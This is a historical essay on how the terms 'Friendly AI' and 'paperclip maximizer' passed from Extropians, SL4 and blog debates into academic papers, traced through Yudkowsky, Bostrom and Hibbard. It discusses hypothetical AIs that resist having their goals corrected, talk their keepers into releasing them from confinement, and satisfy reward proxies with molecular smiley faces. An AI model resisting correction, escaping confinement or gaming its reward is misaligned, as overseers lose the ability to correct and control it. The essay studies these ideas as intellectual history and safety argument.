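# How terms coined on AI risk mailing lists and blogs entered academic literature

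## Where were the terms coined, and what counts as entering the academic literature?

Much of the vocabulary researchers use for the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence comes from outside universities. Between 2000 and 2012, a handful of terms passed from email lists, self-published web documents and blogs into conference papers, philosophy journals and a leading computer science textbook. Four of them are well enough documented to trace. *Friendly AI* is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, called an advanced AI designed to benefit humanity. The *paperclip maximizer* is an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. An *AI box* keeps an advanced AI isolated except for a narrow channel to its human keepers. The *basic AI drives* are tendencies, such as self-protection, that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro expected in almost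 any goal-seeking AI.

Friendly AI comes from web documents Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 and 2001. The earliest surviving mention of the paperclip-making machine is in a mailing list message from March 2003. The AI box is an older idea that became known through role-playing experiments Yudkowsky ran in 2002. Omohundro set out the basic AI drives in a 2008 paper, not on a mailing list.

### The lists, the Institute and the blogs

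The Extropians list is the oldest of the settings. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Max More and Tom Bell founded their organisation, the Extropy Institute, in 1990, and its email list opened in 1991. Perry Metzger started the list, and More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, remembered him as "an incredibly prolific poster" who later quit abruptly.

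*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which introduces a recent tool for searching the surviving archive, counts 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over some eight years. Citing Wikipedia, it names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the notable members. AI was one of many topics on the list, alongside Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology and politics.

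In April 1999, in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a restricted mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence. He asked applicants he did not know to explain themselves before he let them in. Its successor was SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", his label for the most startling class of ideas about the future. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000. Two years later, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators who preferred advanced topics to going over the basics. By one count its archive holds 21,302 messages, about a sixth as many as the older Extropians archive.

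The record of who took part relies partly on memory. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, names More, Hanson, Drexler, the cryptographer Hal Finney, Christine Peterson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as the big names of the period, but the writer is no longer sure which of them were on SL4.

Months later, on 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose, according to a tax form quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there at length. LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of his posts, opened in 2009 and soon drew far more traffic than SL4.

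Many of the same people stayed as the settings changed every few years, and a few of them also had university careers. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Bostrom became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. People active in both the online circle and academic publishing, who could carry terms from one to the other, are called *bridging figures* below.

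### Why scholars could hardly cite these texts

Most of the writers had no academic post. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that Yudkowsky never attended college. His Institute (SIAI) had existed for more than ten years when Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, observed that it had no publications in established peer-reviewed journals. Muehlhauser was then an outside sympathiser and became its executive director later that year. Journals are only part of the academic literature, however, and Yudkowsky had already contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a scholarly collection published in 2008.

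Vocabulary was a second obstacle. Muehlhauser complained that an outsider had to read dozens of interdependent blog posts and articles to learn the Institute's answer to a simple question. Many of the special words in them had ordinary equivalents. His example was a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky, which introduced "volition" for what a person would want if fully informed, though philosophers already had a large and precise literature on that idea. The paper also used "spread" and "muddle" where a philosopher would have written "uncertainty" and "inconsistency". A journal would have expected Yudkowsky to adopt the existing words or argue for replacing them. Scholars have little reason to borrow a coinage that duplicates an established expression.

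The shortage of papers was also partly a choice. Within weeks of arguing for journals, Muehlhauser posted the opposite case, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that articles on websites, including Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have won more attention than their journal versions, and that journal articles took time and money. By December, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he was defending the choice as policy, telling supporters that journals delayed publication by four months to two years and that the Institute was not trying to get anyone tenure. He also estimated that 30 to 40 papers had yet to be written, though their ideas already existed in blog posts, emails and people's heads.

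That is a reasonable way to run a small group in a hurry, but it left outsiders with nothing definite to argue against. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, found the Institute's arguments too vague to rebut properly, because its public writing did not show which of several possible replies it would defend. Muehlhauser read a draft and largely agreed, saying that the complaints were either correct or had not been answered in clear argumentative writing. The habit continued after the Institute changed its name, and Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, still described much of the thinking on existential risk from AI as informally written.

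Even scholars willing to cite such material faced problems with the texts themselves. List messages had no editor or referee. Web addresses changed, and most of the links in the old Extropians messages no longer work. The longer documents came out in numbered versions. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that version 2.0a of Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* was "rushed out in time for the Foresight Gathering" in May 2000. A reference to such a document is ambiguous unless it gives the version, and writers often made smaller changes to web pages without recording a date.

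Blog posts could change within hours. In November 2008, during a long debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, Hanson used "unfriendly" to describe an innovation that let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he used the word for an AI's values and behaviour, and Hanson rewrote the sentence. The book version, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), prints the new sentence, and the old one survives in it only because Yudkowsky had quoted it. The book also has other corrections and added citations. Anyone relying on the book for 2008 usage would miss a small but telling misunderstanding of the Institute's central term.

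### Four steps from coinage to independent uptake

"Entering the academic literature" can mean several things, and people who disagree about when a term did so are often dating different events. Suppose, as an invented example, that in May 2001 a list subscriber describes an AI that keeps the street lamps burning in an abandoned town, and calls this the "lamplighter problem". In 2004 a philosopher who reads the list tells the story in a conference paper, with no reference. A 2007 journal article discusses the problem and gives the address of the original message. In 2011 two engineers with no connection to the list find the term in that article and use it in their own paper on building controls.

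| Step | Definition | The lamplighter problem | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinage | Earliest recorded use of the expression in its special sense | List message, 2001 | List archives, saved web pages |
| First academic use | Earliest known appearance of the term or example in academic literature, credited or not | Conference paper, 2004 | The full text of papers and books |
| First citation | Earliest known academic reference to the post, page or paper that set the term out | Journal article, 2007 | Reference lists |
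| Independent uptake | Use by scholars with no tie to the lists or the Singularity Institute | Engineers' paper, 2011 | Affiliations, acknowledgements, lists of posters |

Academic literature here means journals, edited scholarly books, refereed conference proceedings and university textbooks. It excludes working papers on the Institute's website, as well as preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review).

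The steps can happen in a different order or at the same time. If the philosopher writing in 2004 had given the address of the message, the first use and first citation would have coincided. If the subscriber had invented the term for a conference paper, its coinage would also have been its first academic use, and the lists would have played no part. Many terms presumably reach the second step, in a paper by a friend of the person who coined them, and go no further.

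Independent uptake is the most informative step and the hardest to establish. The philosopher's paper shows that someone inside the circle could get the story past a conference's reviewers. The engineers' paper shows that strangers found the term useful, which is much better evidence that its use no longer depended on that circle. However, it is not always clear what counts as a tie to the circle. A salary from the Institute plainly counts, as do regular posts to a list or a paper written with a member of the staff. Attending one talk by Yudkowsky probably should not. A scholar who cites the lamplighter message only to dismiss it has cited the term's source, but uptake requires putting the term to some use.

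### Finding the dates, and getting them wrong

To find where a term was coined, the historian searches the list archives for the phrase and its variants, then reads the surrounding thread to see whether the writer treats the idea as new. To trace citations, the historian starts with the reference lists of early papers and follows them back to the posts and pages they name. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated snapshots of web pages, fills some of the gaps. If the philosopher's homepage lacks the lamplighter paper on 1 March and has it on 8 March, the paper went online between those dates. Identical copies from later months are good evidence that nobody revised it in the meantime.

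The worst gap in the Extropians list's archive is at the beginning. In June 1999 Yudkowsky learned from another subscriber that the list had begun as a paid, members-only service and that nobody had archived its early days. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. The surviving archive seems to start in July 1996, when More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, told subscribers that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing on the archive. That leaves about five years in which somebody could have used almost any of these terms without leaving a record. The list later broke down and reopened on a new platform, and by one reader's account the new archive starts about a year and a half after the old one ends.

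Publication dates also mislead because papers exist for months or years before they appear. In June 2006 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued with Yudkowsky over two draft papers, one on AI and existential risk and the other on heuristics and biases, in a message he sent to SL4 and copied to three other lists (Hibbard 2006, *Re: Two draft papers*). The finished papers came out in 2008 as chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Subscribers to the four lists therefore had two years to pick up phrases from the drafts, and if one of them had printed such a phrase in 2007, that publication would look like the source by date alone. Similarly, when a list message precedes a conference paper by a few months, the author may have finished the paper before sending the message.

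Online copies cause the opposite mistake. An author who corrects the web version of a printed paper may add a reference or a newer term, and a reader who takes that copy for the original will date the addition too early. Readers can confirm the original wording only from the printed volume or an early snapshot.

Search tools such as Google Scholar cover the proceedings of small conferences from the early 2000s unevenly, and a full-text search cannot find a printed volume that nobody has scanned. Even with good coverage, searching for the name will miss a paper that tells the lamplighter story without using it. Searches for common words also return unrelated work, as when "friendly AI" brings up papers on user-friendly software. Because the Institute changed its name, reference lists can show the same document under two publishers, which splits its citation count.

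Most of these errors make a date too late. A newly found message or volume can only move a coinage, a first use or a first citation earlier, so each of those dates means "no later than". The date of independent uptake can move either way. If one of the two engineers turned up among the posters in an old list archive, their paper would no longer qualify, and the search for an outsider would have to start again from 2011.

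## How did "Friendly AI" become a term that scholars could cite?

At the start of September 2000, subscribers to the Extropians list still used "friendly" as an ordinary adjective. On 5 September, in a thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?", Michael Lorrey quoted a subscriber who had put the word in quotation marks and doubted that a superior mind would care about human problems at all. Yudkowsky joined in the same day, writing "friendly AI" with a lowercase f, and told Lorrey that nobody could build one without being a friend to it.

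By 29 September, "Friendly" had a capital F. Another subscriber, Andrew Lias, asked what everyone meant by the word, and Yudkowsky answered with a sentence from "a work in progress". By that definition, "Friendly behavior" was at least a partial engineering success if the AI never destroyed or altered a sentient being without permission, and tried to carry out legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences.

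The work in progress almost certainly grew out of the design notes for a self-improving AI that Yudkowsky had announced, about half finished, in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998). In November 2000 he described "Friendly AI" as a semi-independent section of those notes. He also admitted that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about the issue, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective.

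The term may have appeared on SL4 just as early. On 24 October 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had "traded comments on Friendly AI on the SL4 mailing list", though he may have been summarising the exchange in his own words. Goertzel's SL4 message of 1 October, which Brian Atkins copied to the Extropians the next day, discusses compassionate and selfish AIs at length but never uses the phrase. The safest date for the coinage is September 2000, in Yudkowsky's emails and the unpublished paper behind them.

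In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians on 18 April that the "small subpaper" he had begun in September had grown to 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of its parent document. After several more drafts, he released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 as *Creating Friendly AI*.

### What the capital F meant

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term to AIs that are advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit humans without harming them. Yudkowsky set no upper limit on such an AI's intelligence. This makes the problem hard because an AI that can rewrite its own code may become far more intelligent than its builders. He therefore ruled out every safeguard that depends on the AI staying unintelligent or believing something false. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force, so safety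 depends on the AI's own goals staying benevolent every time it changes itself.

*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction by the Institute that KurzweilAI.net carried that May, uses a car factory to explain the difficulty. Suppose an AI's highest goal, or "supergoal", is to paint cars green, and the AI treats that goal as correct by definition. The plan then changes to red. If the AI can foresee the effects of its own redesign, it predicts that a version of itself with the new goal will paint cars red, which is a bad outcome by the only standard it has. So it resists the change, even without malice or a survival instinct. It would resist any attempt to make its goals more flexible for the same reason, so programmers have to build in the flexibility before the AI is capable enough to stop them.

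The proposed solution was to have the AI treat its goals as it should treat facts. If a programmer types "the sky is blue", a well-designed AI records that a person who probably knows about skies has said so. When the programmer adds that the sky is purple at night, the AI revises its belief, because the programmer's word was its only reason for holding it. An AI that holds its supergoals in the same way, as probable interpretations of what its makers intended, can treat a correction as evidence about those goals. It has no reason to resist the correction, and it has a reason to make its next version equally open to correction.

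The argument about green paint is sound if the AI plans ahead and has a fixed goal. The proposed solution, an AI that holds its goals provisionally, is weaker because the AI needs some way to tell a real correction from a programmer's mistake or an intruder's order. Yudkowsky's early critics found that part of the design unfinished.

Yudkowsky wrote that by "Friendly" he meant a set of external behaviours, and that he was not proposing to copy human friendship instincts. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, the capital marks a term of art. A Friendly AI need not be personable or fun to be around, or even obey a rule against killing. Yudkowsky asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has explicitly requested it, and he left open the possibility that AIs could face such cases too.

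Yudkowsky kept revising what the goal should be. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) replaced the part of the theory that described Friendliness and attached a "misleading terminology alert" to the name. His later glossary entry, *Friendly AI*, defined the term as an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealised version of humane values, and added that some things, such as a rock, are neither Friendly nor unFriendly. The name stayed in use through several versions of the theory because it stood for an aim, and an author could cite it without accepting any particular design.

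### An invitation to academics

In April and June 2001, Yudkowsky asked for comments from "the academic and futurist communities". The futurists were much more likely to reply. In October 2000, when the idea came up on the Extropians list, the writer Damien Broderick had predicted that mainstream AI researchers would find it premature, as if the designers of a horse and buggy were fitting a windshield for the sound barrier. This was not his own view, and Yudkowsky laughed it off. But the Institute was telling readers that true AI could arrive within ten years, a belief it called "confessedly unconservative", and an academic who disagreed had little reason to open a nearly book-length document.

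Yudkowsky was also selective about whose ideas he engaged with. In the autumn of 2000, Minsky came to hear him talk about friendly AI at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Minsky worried that an AI told to solve Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interruptions. Yudkowsky thought this elementary. He told the Extropians that Minsky "hasn't gotten very far" and that he had written Minsky off unless something new came up.

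Two people with doctorates did provide endorsements. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Drexler credited the Institute with starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. Strangers could see from these endorsements that serious people had read the work, but they were not peer review, and both men already belonged to the circle around the lists.

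The document's web address and section numbers also changed. It was at one address in April 2001, another by May 2003 and a third by 2008. The passage that finally defines Friendliness is section 4.3.3.4 in the April 2001 draft, but a 2003 critique cites it as 3.4.4, and it is 5.6.3 in the later typeset edition.

### Would the goals last?

Despite his praise, Goertzel doubted that Friendliness would last. Five months before the launch, in his online diary, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) accepted that AIs would lack human aggression and jealousy, since they would never have fought for mates or hidden from predators. But he expected them to be indifferent to people because they would find one another more interesting. They would also compete for computing power, and an AI trying to improve itself might test a risky change on a copy. The resulting variation, combined with competition,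 would produce selection. In experiments with genetic algorithms, which are programs that evolve solutions, he had found that the starting point matters little in the long run, so he thought Friendliness could end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list".

Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI would foresee this and would not make copies whose Friendliness could change. Goertzel accepted this for the first AIs able to reproduce on their own, but doubted it for "the 99'th generation after that". Yudkowsky's reply works if one AI, or a few, can check every successor. It is much weaker if many owners run many AIs with competing purposes, as Goertzel envisioned. Neither man could show which situation would arise, so the objection remains conditional.

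Seven years later, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather raised a simpler version of the doubt in *Robot Ethics*, a paper for the computer ethics conference ETHICOMP 2008. They argued that "Friendly AI" would not work. They accepted Yudkowsky's premise that human values come largely from evolution and that an AI without that history should not be expected to share them, but they used it to argue against him. In their view, an AI that can change its own programming may pursue some goals by altering others. If its nature is alien, many of its goals will conflict with an inserted directive such as "feel sympathetic towards humanity", and it will first drop the directives that least fit its nature. They proposed instead giving machines a nature like ours, as social beings whom people treat as equals, so that an ethics like ours would follow.

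The objection assumes that an AI has a nature of its own before anyone gives it goals, and that the goals are then added on top. The Institute had rejected this view in 2001. It described Friendly AI as building the nature itself, and argued that good behaviour need not be imposed on a mind that has no contrary desires. The green-paint argument also counts against the paper, since a self-modifying AI judges each change by its present goals and will normally protect them. The objection therefore fails against the intended design, though it has more force against a botched one, in which programmers give an AI several goals that turn out to conflict. The authors' own remedy has the same problem, because a machine with a human-like nature could rewrite that nature too, and they admitted that their approach came with no guarantee.

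The paper by Blake and colleagues matters to the history of the term less for its argument than for putting "Friendly AI" in a title and citing *Creating Friendly AI*. Its reference list gives that document's web address, with the Singularity Institute as author and Yudkowsky in brackets as the original writer. Bostrom had already discussed the friendliness of a superintelligence in a 2003 conference paper, but he knew Yudkowsky from the mailing lists. Blake and colleagues set out to refute *Creating Friendly AI*, so their paper counts as a citation but not as independent adoption.

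### Who would define the goals?

Hibbard had raised different questions five years earlier. He was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book on superintelligent machines, and he also argued on SL4, so he was as much a participant as an outside critic. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked both *Creating Friendly AI* and a shorter set of design guidelines the Institute had drawn from it. He posted the critique to SL4 and the AGI list, and Yudkowsky answered it point by point the next day.

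The first disagreement was about politics. Yudkowsky had written that any rules Congress passed would be unworkable, and that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle the problem. Hibbard replied that the AIs' owners, not the researchers, would choose their values. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on "the $5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", and that those organizations would build in their own values, profit for companies and power for governments, unless a public movement forced regulation on them.

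Yudkowsky thought this missed the danger. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to give it chosen values could give it values fair to the whole species, while anyone who understood less would destroy the world by accident. People struggling over an AI's values were, in his words, "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". Later that month he challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard said that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, and he eventually wrote a draft rule at the Institute's request.

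Hibbard's argument is stronger here. A builder could choose fair values, but that is no evidence that a company or a ministry would. Yudkowsky's assurance that nobody with the necessary skill would do something "small and mean" is a hope about character. The forecast about who would own the machines has also come true. Yudkowsky's best point is that if an AI improves itself to superintelligence very quickly, as he expected, regulators may have nothing to inspect until it is too late. Goertzel suggested during the debate that the real disagreement was about how fast the change would happen, and he was probably right.

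Hibbard's second complaint was that the guidelines required the AI to seek "valid" and "good" supergoals, respect programmers' intentions and correct what was "mistaken", without rigorously defining any of these terms. Yudkowsky conceded the point at once, writing that the 2001 document was "confessedly incomplete" and that he was working on the gap. The gap weakens the sky-is-blue scheme, because an AI built to accept corrections needs a standard for what counts as a correction. Two and a half years later, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) granted that Yudkowsky's newer theory had removed this ambiguity but complained that it still discounted politics.

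Hibbard's third objection was that only a superintelligence could apply the document's definition of Friendliness. The AI would have to know most humans well enough to separate what they all share from what is peculiar to each, and Hibbard asked what would guide it until then. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should stay out of the real world and, if it had to act, do roughly what its programmer said. He conceded most of the point by agreeing that the theory would be unfinished until somebody specified how to teach the AI.

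Hibbard's last objection has held up least well. He argued that *Creating Friendly AI* relied on Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities on evidence, while real intelligence also needs reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning. They were partly addressing different questions, since knowing a rule for ideal reasoning is not enough to build a reasoner that runs on an affordable computer. Whichever of them was right, what the AI should value remains an open question.

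### From web page to Oxford University Press

By 2006 Yudkowsky wanted people to stop citing *Creating Friendly AI*. That June he sent SL4 a draft of his AI chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković were editing for Oxford University Press. He called the chapter "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 document. A week later he could think of only one positive proposal in the old document that he would still call correct, a piece of standard mathematics, though he stood by some of its criticisms of other people's methods.

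The finished chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", appeared in 2008. It mainly argues that people misjudge AI because they imagine a human mind in a machine. Possible minds vary enormously, so an AI would not be kind or hostile by default, and its capability does not determine what it will want. An AI could also improve itself abruptly, so the theory of how to give it good goals has to come before the AI does. Yudkowsky distinguished philosophical failure, in which the builders succeed in making something that turns out not to be worth having, from technical failure, in which the AI does not do what its builders thought they had designed it to do.

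Hibbard became the chapter's example of technical failure because he had published something Yudkowsky could cite. The book's editors wanted Yudkowsky to quote named people who held the views he opposed. Yudkowsky explained to Hibbard that he had met most of these views in conversation or on email lists, and that nobody expects an email written in thirty minutes to meet the standards of a journal. So although their disagreement had come out of list debates, he searched Hibbard's publications for a passage to quote, and found one in what he called a peer-reviewed AI journal. It was actually a three-page piece from 2001 in *ACM SIGGRAPH Computer Graphics*, a computer graphics publication, and Hibbard later referred to it as a column.

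In that column, Hibbard had proposed machines that first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then have what they learned wired in as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI, once powerful enough, would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He had made the same argument on the SL4 mailing list three years earlier, in May 2003, objecting that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy Hibbard's scheme. The argument therefore moved from a list message into an Oxford volume with only the example changed, and in print it was directed at Hibbard's column.

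Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could not be too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from sorting them as the programmer wants. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked good, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked bad. Both "smiling human" and "anything smile-shaped" fit these examples. When the AI later meets a molecular smiley, it can see that the smiley is not human, but nothing in the examples indicates that the difference matters. More intelligence does not supply the missing information about what the programmers wanted the AI to value.

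Yudkowsky was right about this, and Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails. Hibbard had a stronger case when he complained that the chapter criticised an idea he had dropped. By 2004 he was proposing that the AI keep relearning what happiness is, with human agreement as the reward. Yudkowsky thought this changed nothing important, because an AI could substitute tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" for human agreement as easily as it could substitute smileys for smiles. He kept the old quotation because he could not find an equally clear paragraph in Hibbard's later papers, and added a footnote directing readers to both sides of the dispute.

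The quarrel ended more amicably than it began. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Hibbard opened a long public exchange, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, by looking for common ground. Hibbard's personal web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists a note from that September called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". It also records that he won a Singularity Institute prize for a paper on AGI safety and became a research associate there in December.

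The chapter was a better source to cite than the mailing lists or the 2001 document because it had a university press, two academic editors, fixed page numbers and a date, and Yudkowsky still believed what it said. The leading AI textbook soon referred to it for Friendly AI, as Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* notes, and by 2011 the term was appearing in the titles of papers at the AGI conference. But in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel still cited the 2001 document for the term and remarked that nobody had specified precisely what the term meant. According to a note on the Alignment Forum's *friendly artificial intelligence* page, researchers began replacing "Friendly AI" with "AI alignment" around 2015.

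## Who first wrote about a paperclip maximizer, and how did it reach print?

On 11 March 2003, during an argument about hostile AIs on the Extropians list, Yudkowsky wrote that they would disturb him less if he expected them to have anything beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". No earlier text linking a dangerous AI to paperclips is known. Yudkowsky did not explain the image or present it as new. In the same thread he gave a more technical example, AIXI-tl, which he called "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". AIXI-tl is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for a program that searches for the actions that will earn it the most reward.

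Four and a half months later, Bostrom used a paperclip-making superintelligence as an example in a paper he gave at InterSymp 2003, a conference on systems research and cybernetics held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. The paper is missing from a saved copy of his homepage from 29 July but appears in one from 5 August, so he put it online at about the time the conference ended.

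The example therefore originated in the list message, as far as anyone knows, and Bostrom's paper is its first academic use. The name "paperclip maximizer" came later. Bostrom's paper doesn't use it, and in February 2004 Yudkowsky was still writing "paperclip optimization process".

### Bostrom's argument

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from scientific research to dealing with others. This definition excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is too loosely connected to count as one intellect. The paper is six printed pages long, and Bostrom called it a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

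He began by arguing that superintelligence would be unlike other technologies. It might be the last invention people ever needed to make, because it would invent everything else, from a way to end ageing to weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. He also argued that it could be copied almost for free, and that the step from a roughly human-level machine to a superintelligence might take days rather than years.

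The first paperclip passage in the paper appears under the heading that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel. He thought it equally possible to have a superintelligence whose sole goal is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Both examples illustrate the claim that high intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it, which Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis.

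Bostrom then argued that if moral questions have answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence should be better than people at finding them. Its makers could ask it how they would have judged an outcome if they had thought about it at great length, with better memories and more intelligence. But they would first have to build a machine with the goal of helping them. Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be powerful enough to block any interference with its top goal, and he thought that even one confined to an isolated computer might talk its keepers into releasing it. He therefore concluded that its top goal should be friendliness.

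Bostrom argued that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly, since someone who tries to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend. This is the green-paint argument from the Institute's 2001 introduction to Friendly AI. Bostrom applied it only to minds with a clearly identified top goal, which humans may not have, and concluded that builders should give a superintelligence such a goal.

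That recommendation is riskier than Bostrom made it sound. A friendly machine would stay friendly for the same reason the paperclip maker would resist correction, so an explicit and permanent goal is an advantage only if the builders get it right the first time. *Creating Friendly AI* had proposed that an AI hold its goals provisionally for this reason, but Bostrom, who cited it for friendliness, did not discuss that proposal.

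Bostrom returned to the paperclip example in the final section, on whether to speed up or delay the work. He described two ways people might fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals. They might build it to serve only a select group, or a well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The second failure could produce a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom added a subtler possibility, a world that looks desirable but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

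He nevertheless recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that somebody would eventually build it if it was feasible, so humanity would have to take the risk anyway. A superintelligence that arrived before advanced nanotechnology could protect people from nanotechnological weapons, whereas if nanotechnology came first, they would face both dangers in turn.

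Whether superintelligence should come before nanotechnology depends on how much safer it would become with more time to prepare. Suppose, with invented figures, that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 37 per cent, because the 90 per cent of cases that survive it still face the 30 per cent risk. Bostrom's order, with superintelligence first, is therefore safer on these figures. But if the extra years of preparation halve the risk from superintelligence, the total for the slower order falls to 23.5 per cent, and waiting is safer. Bostrom asked for care but did not consider this trade-off. Later writers have used the paperclip example mostly as a warning, but it first reached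 print in a paper that argued for developing superintelligence quickly.

### The notes and the reprints

The paper's eight notes are all bare references. Three cite Bostrom's own earlier papers, and others cite Drexler on nanotechnology and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge on the singularity. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky's web page on the AI-box experiments for the claim that a confined superintelligence might talk its way out. He cites *Creating Friendly AI* for friendliness and dates it 2003, though version 1.0 came out in June 2001.

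Neither paperclip passage has a note. Bostrom was clearly willing to cite both Yudkowsky and web pages, so the omission is weak evidence that he did not think of the example as Yudkowsky's. The evidence is weak because people seldom footnote a passing illustration, especially one they half remember from an email. The omission had a lasting effect on credit, because a scholar who followed Bostrom's references would find Yudkowsky's views on friendliness and boxing but would have no reason to look for paperclips on the Extropians list.

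The paper also became easier to find than most similar conference papers. The journal *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* reprinted it (Bostrom 2006), and in 2009 the philosopher Susan Schneider included it in her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, which brought it to students who didn't follow cybernetics conferences.

The text of the paper on Bostrom's website is labeled "a slightly revised version" of the printed one, so quotations from it may not match the original. The changes seem to be small. A PDF copy on PhilPapers, which lacks that label, has the Singularity Institute's old web address, while the website text has the address of its successor, MIRI. The website text also corrects the PDF's "perseveres" to "preserves" in a passage about copying a brain. The paperclip passages and the references to Yudkowsky are the same in both. The PDF is therefore probably close to what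 the proceedings printed in 2003, but only the printed volume can confirm the wording.

### Yudkowsky's claim to the idea

In the podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (Harris and Yudkowsky, 2018), the writer Sam Harris asked whether the thought experiment began with Bostrom. Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me," then added, "It could still be Bostrom." He explained that somebody had searched the mailing list where the idea had plausibly started, and that if it did start there, he was the first to mention paperclips. This claim covers only one archive, so either man could have used the example earlier in conversation, in private email or in a draft.

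Yudkowsky also told Harris that he remembered somebody asking what right people had to constrain minds smarter than themselves, since whatever those minds created would surely be worthwhile. He recalled answering that he feared an AI with a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning a rule for scoring outcomes that nobody had chosen. Under such a rule, the highest-scoring thing in the universe might happen to be a tiny molecular shape that looked like a paperclip.

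The March 2003 message does not match this memory very well. It has the paperclips and the hostile AI, but no molecules or random scoring rule in the sentence about them. Yudkowsky evidently thought a fuller version existed. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, probably on the Extropians list or SL4, about an AI whose goals had escaped control and were most efficiently satisfied by paperclip-shaped molecules, but nobody has publicly produced it.

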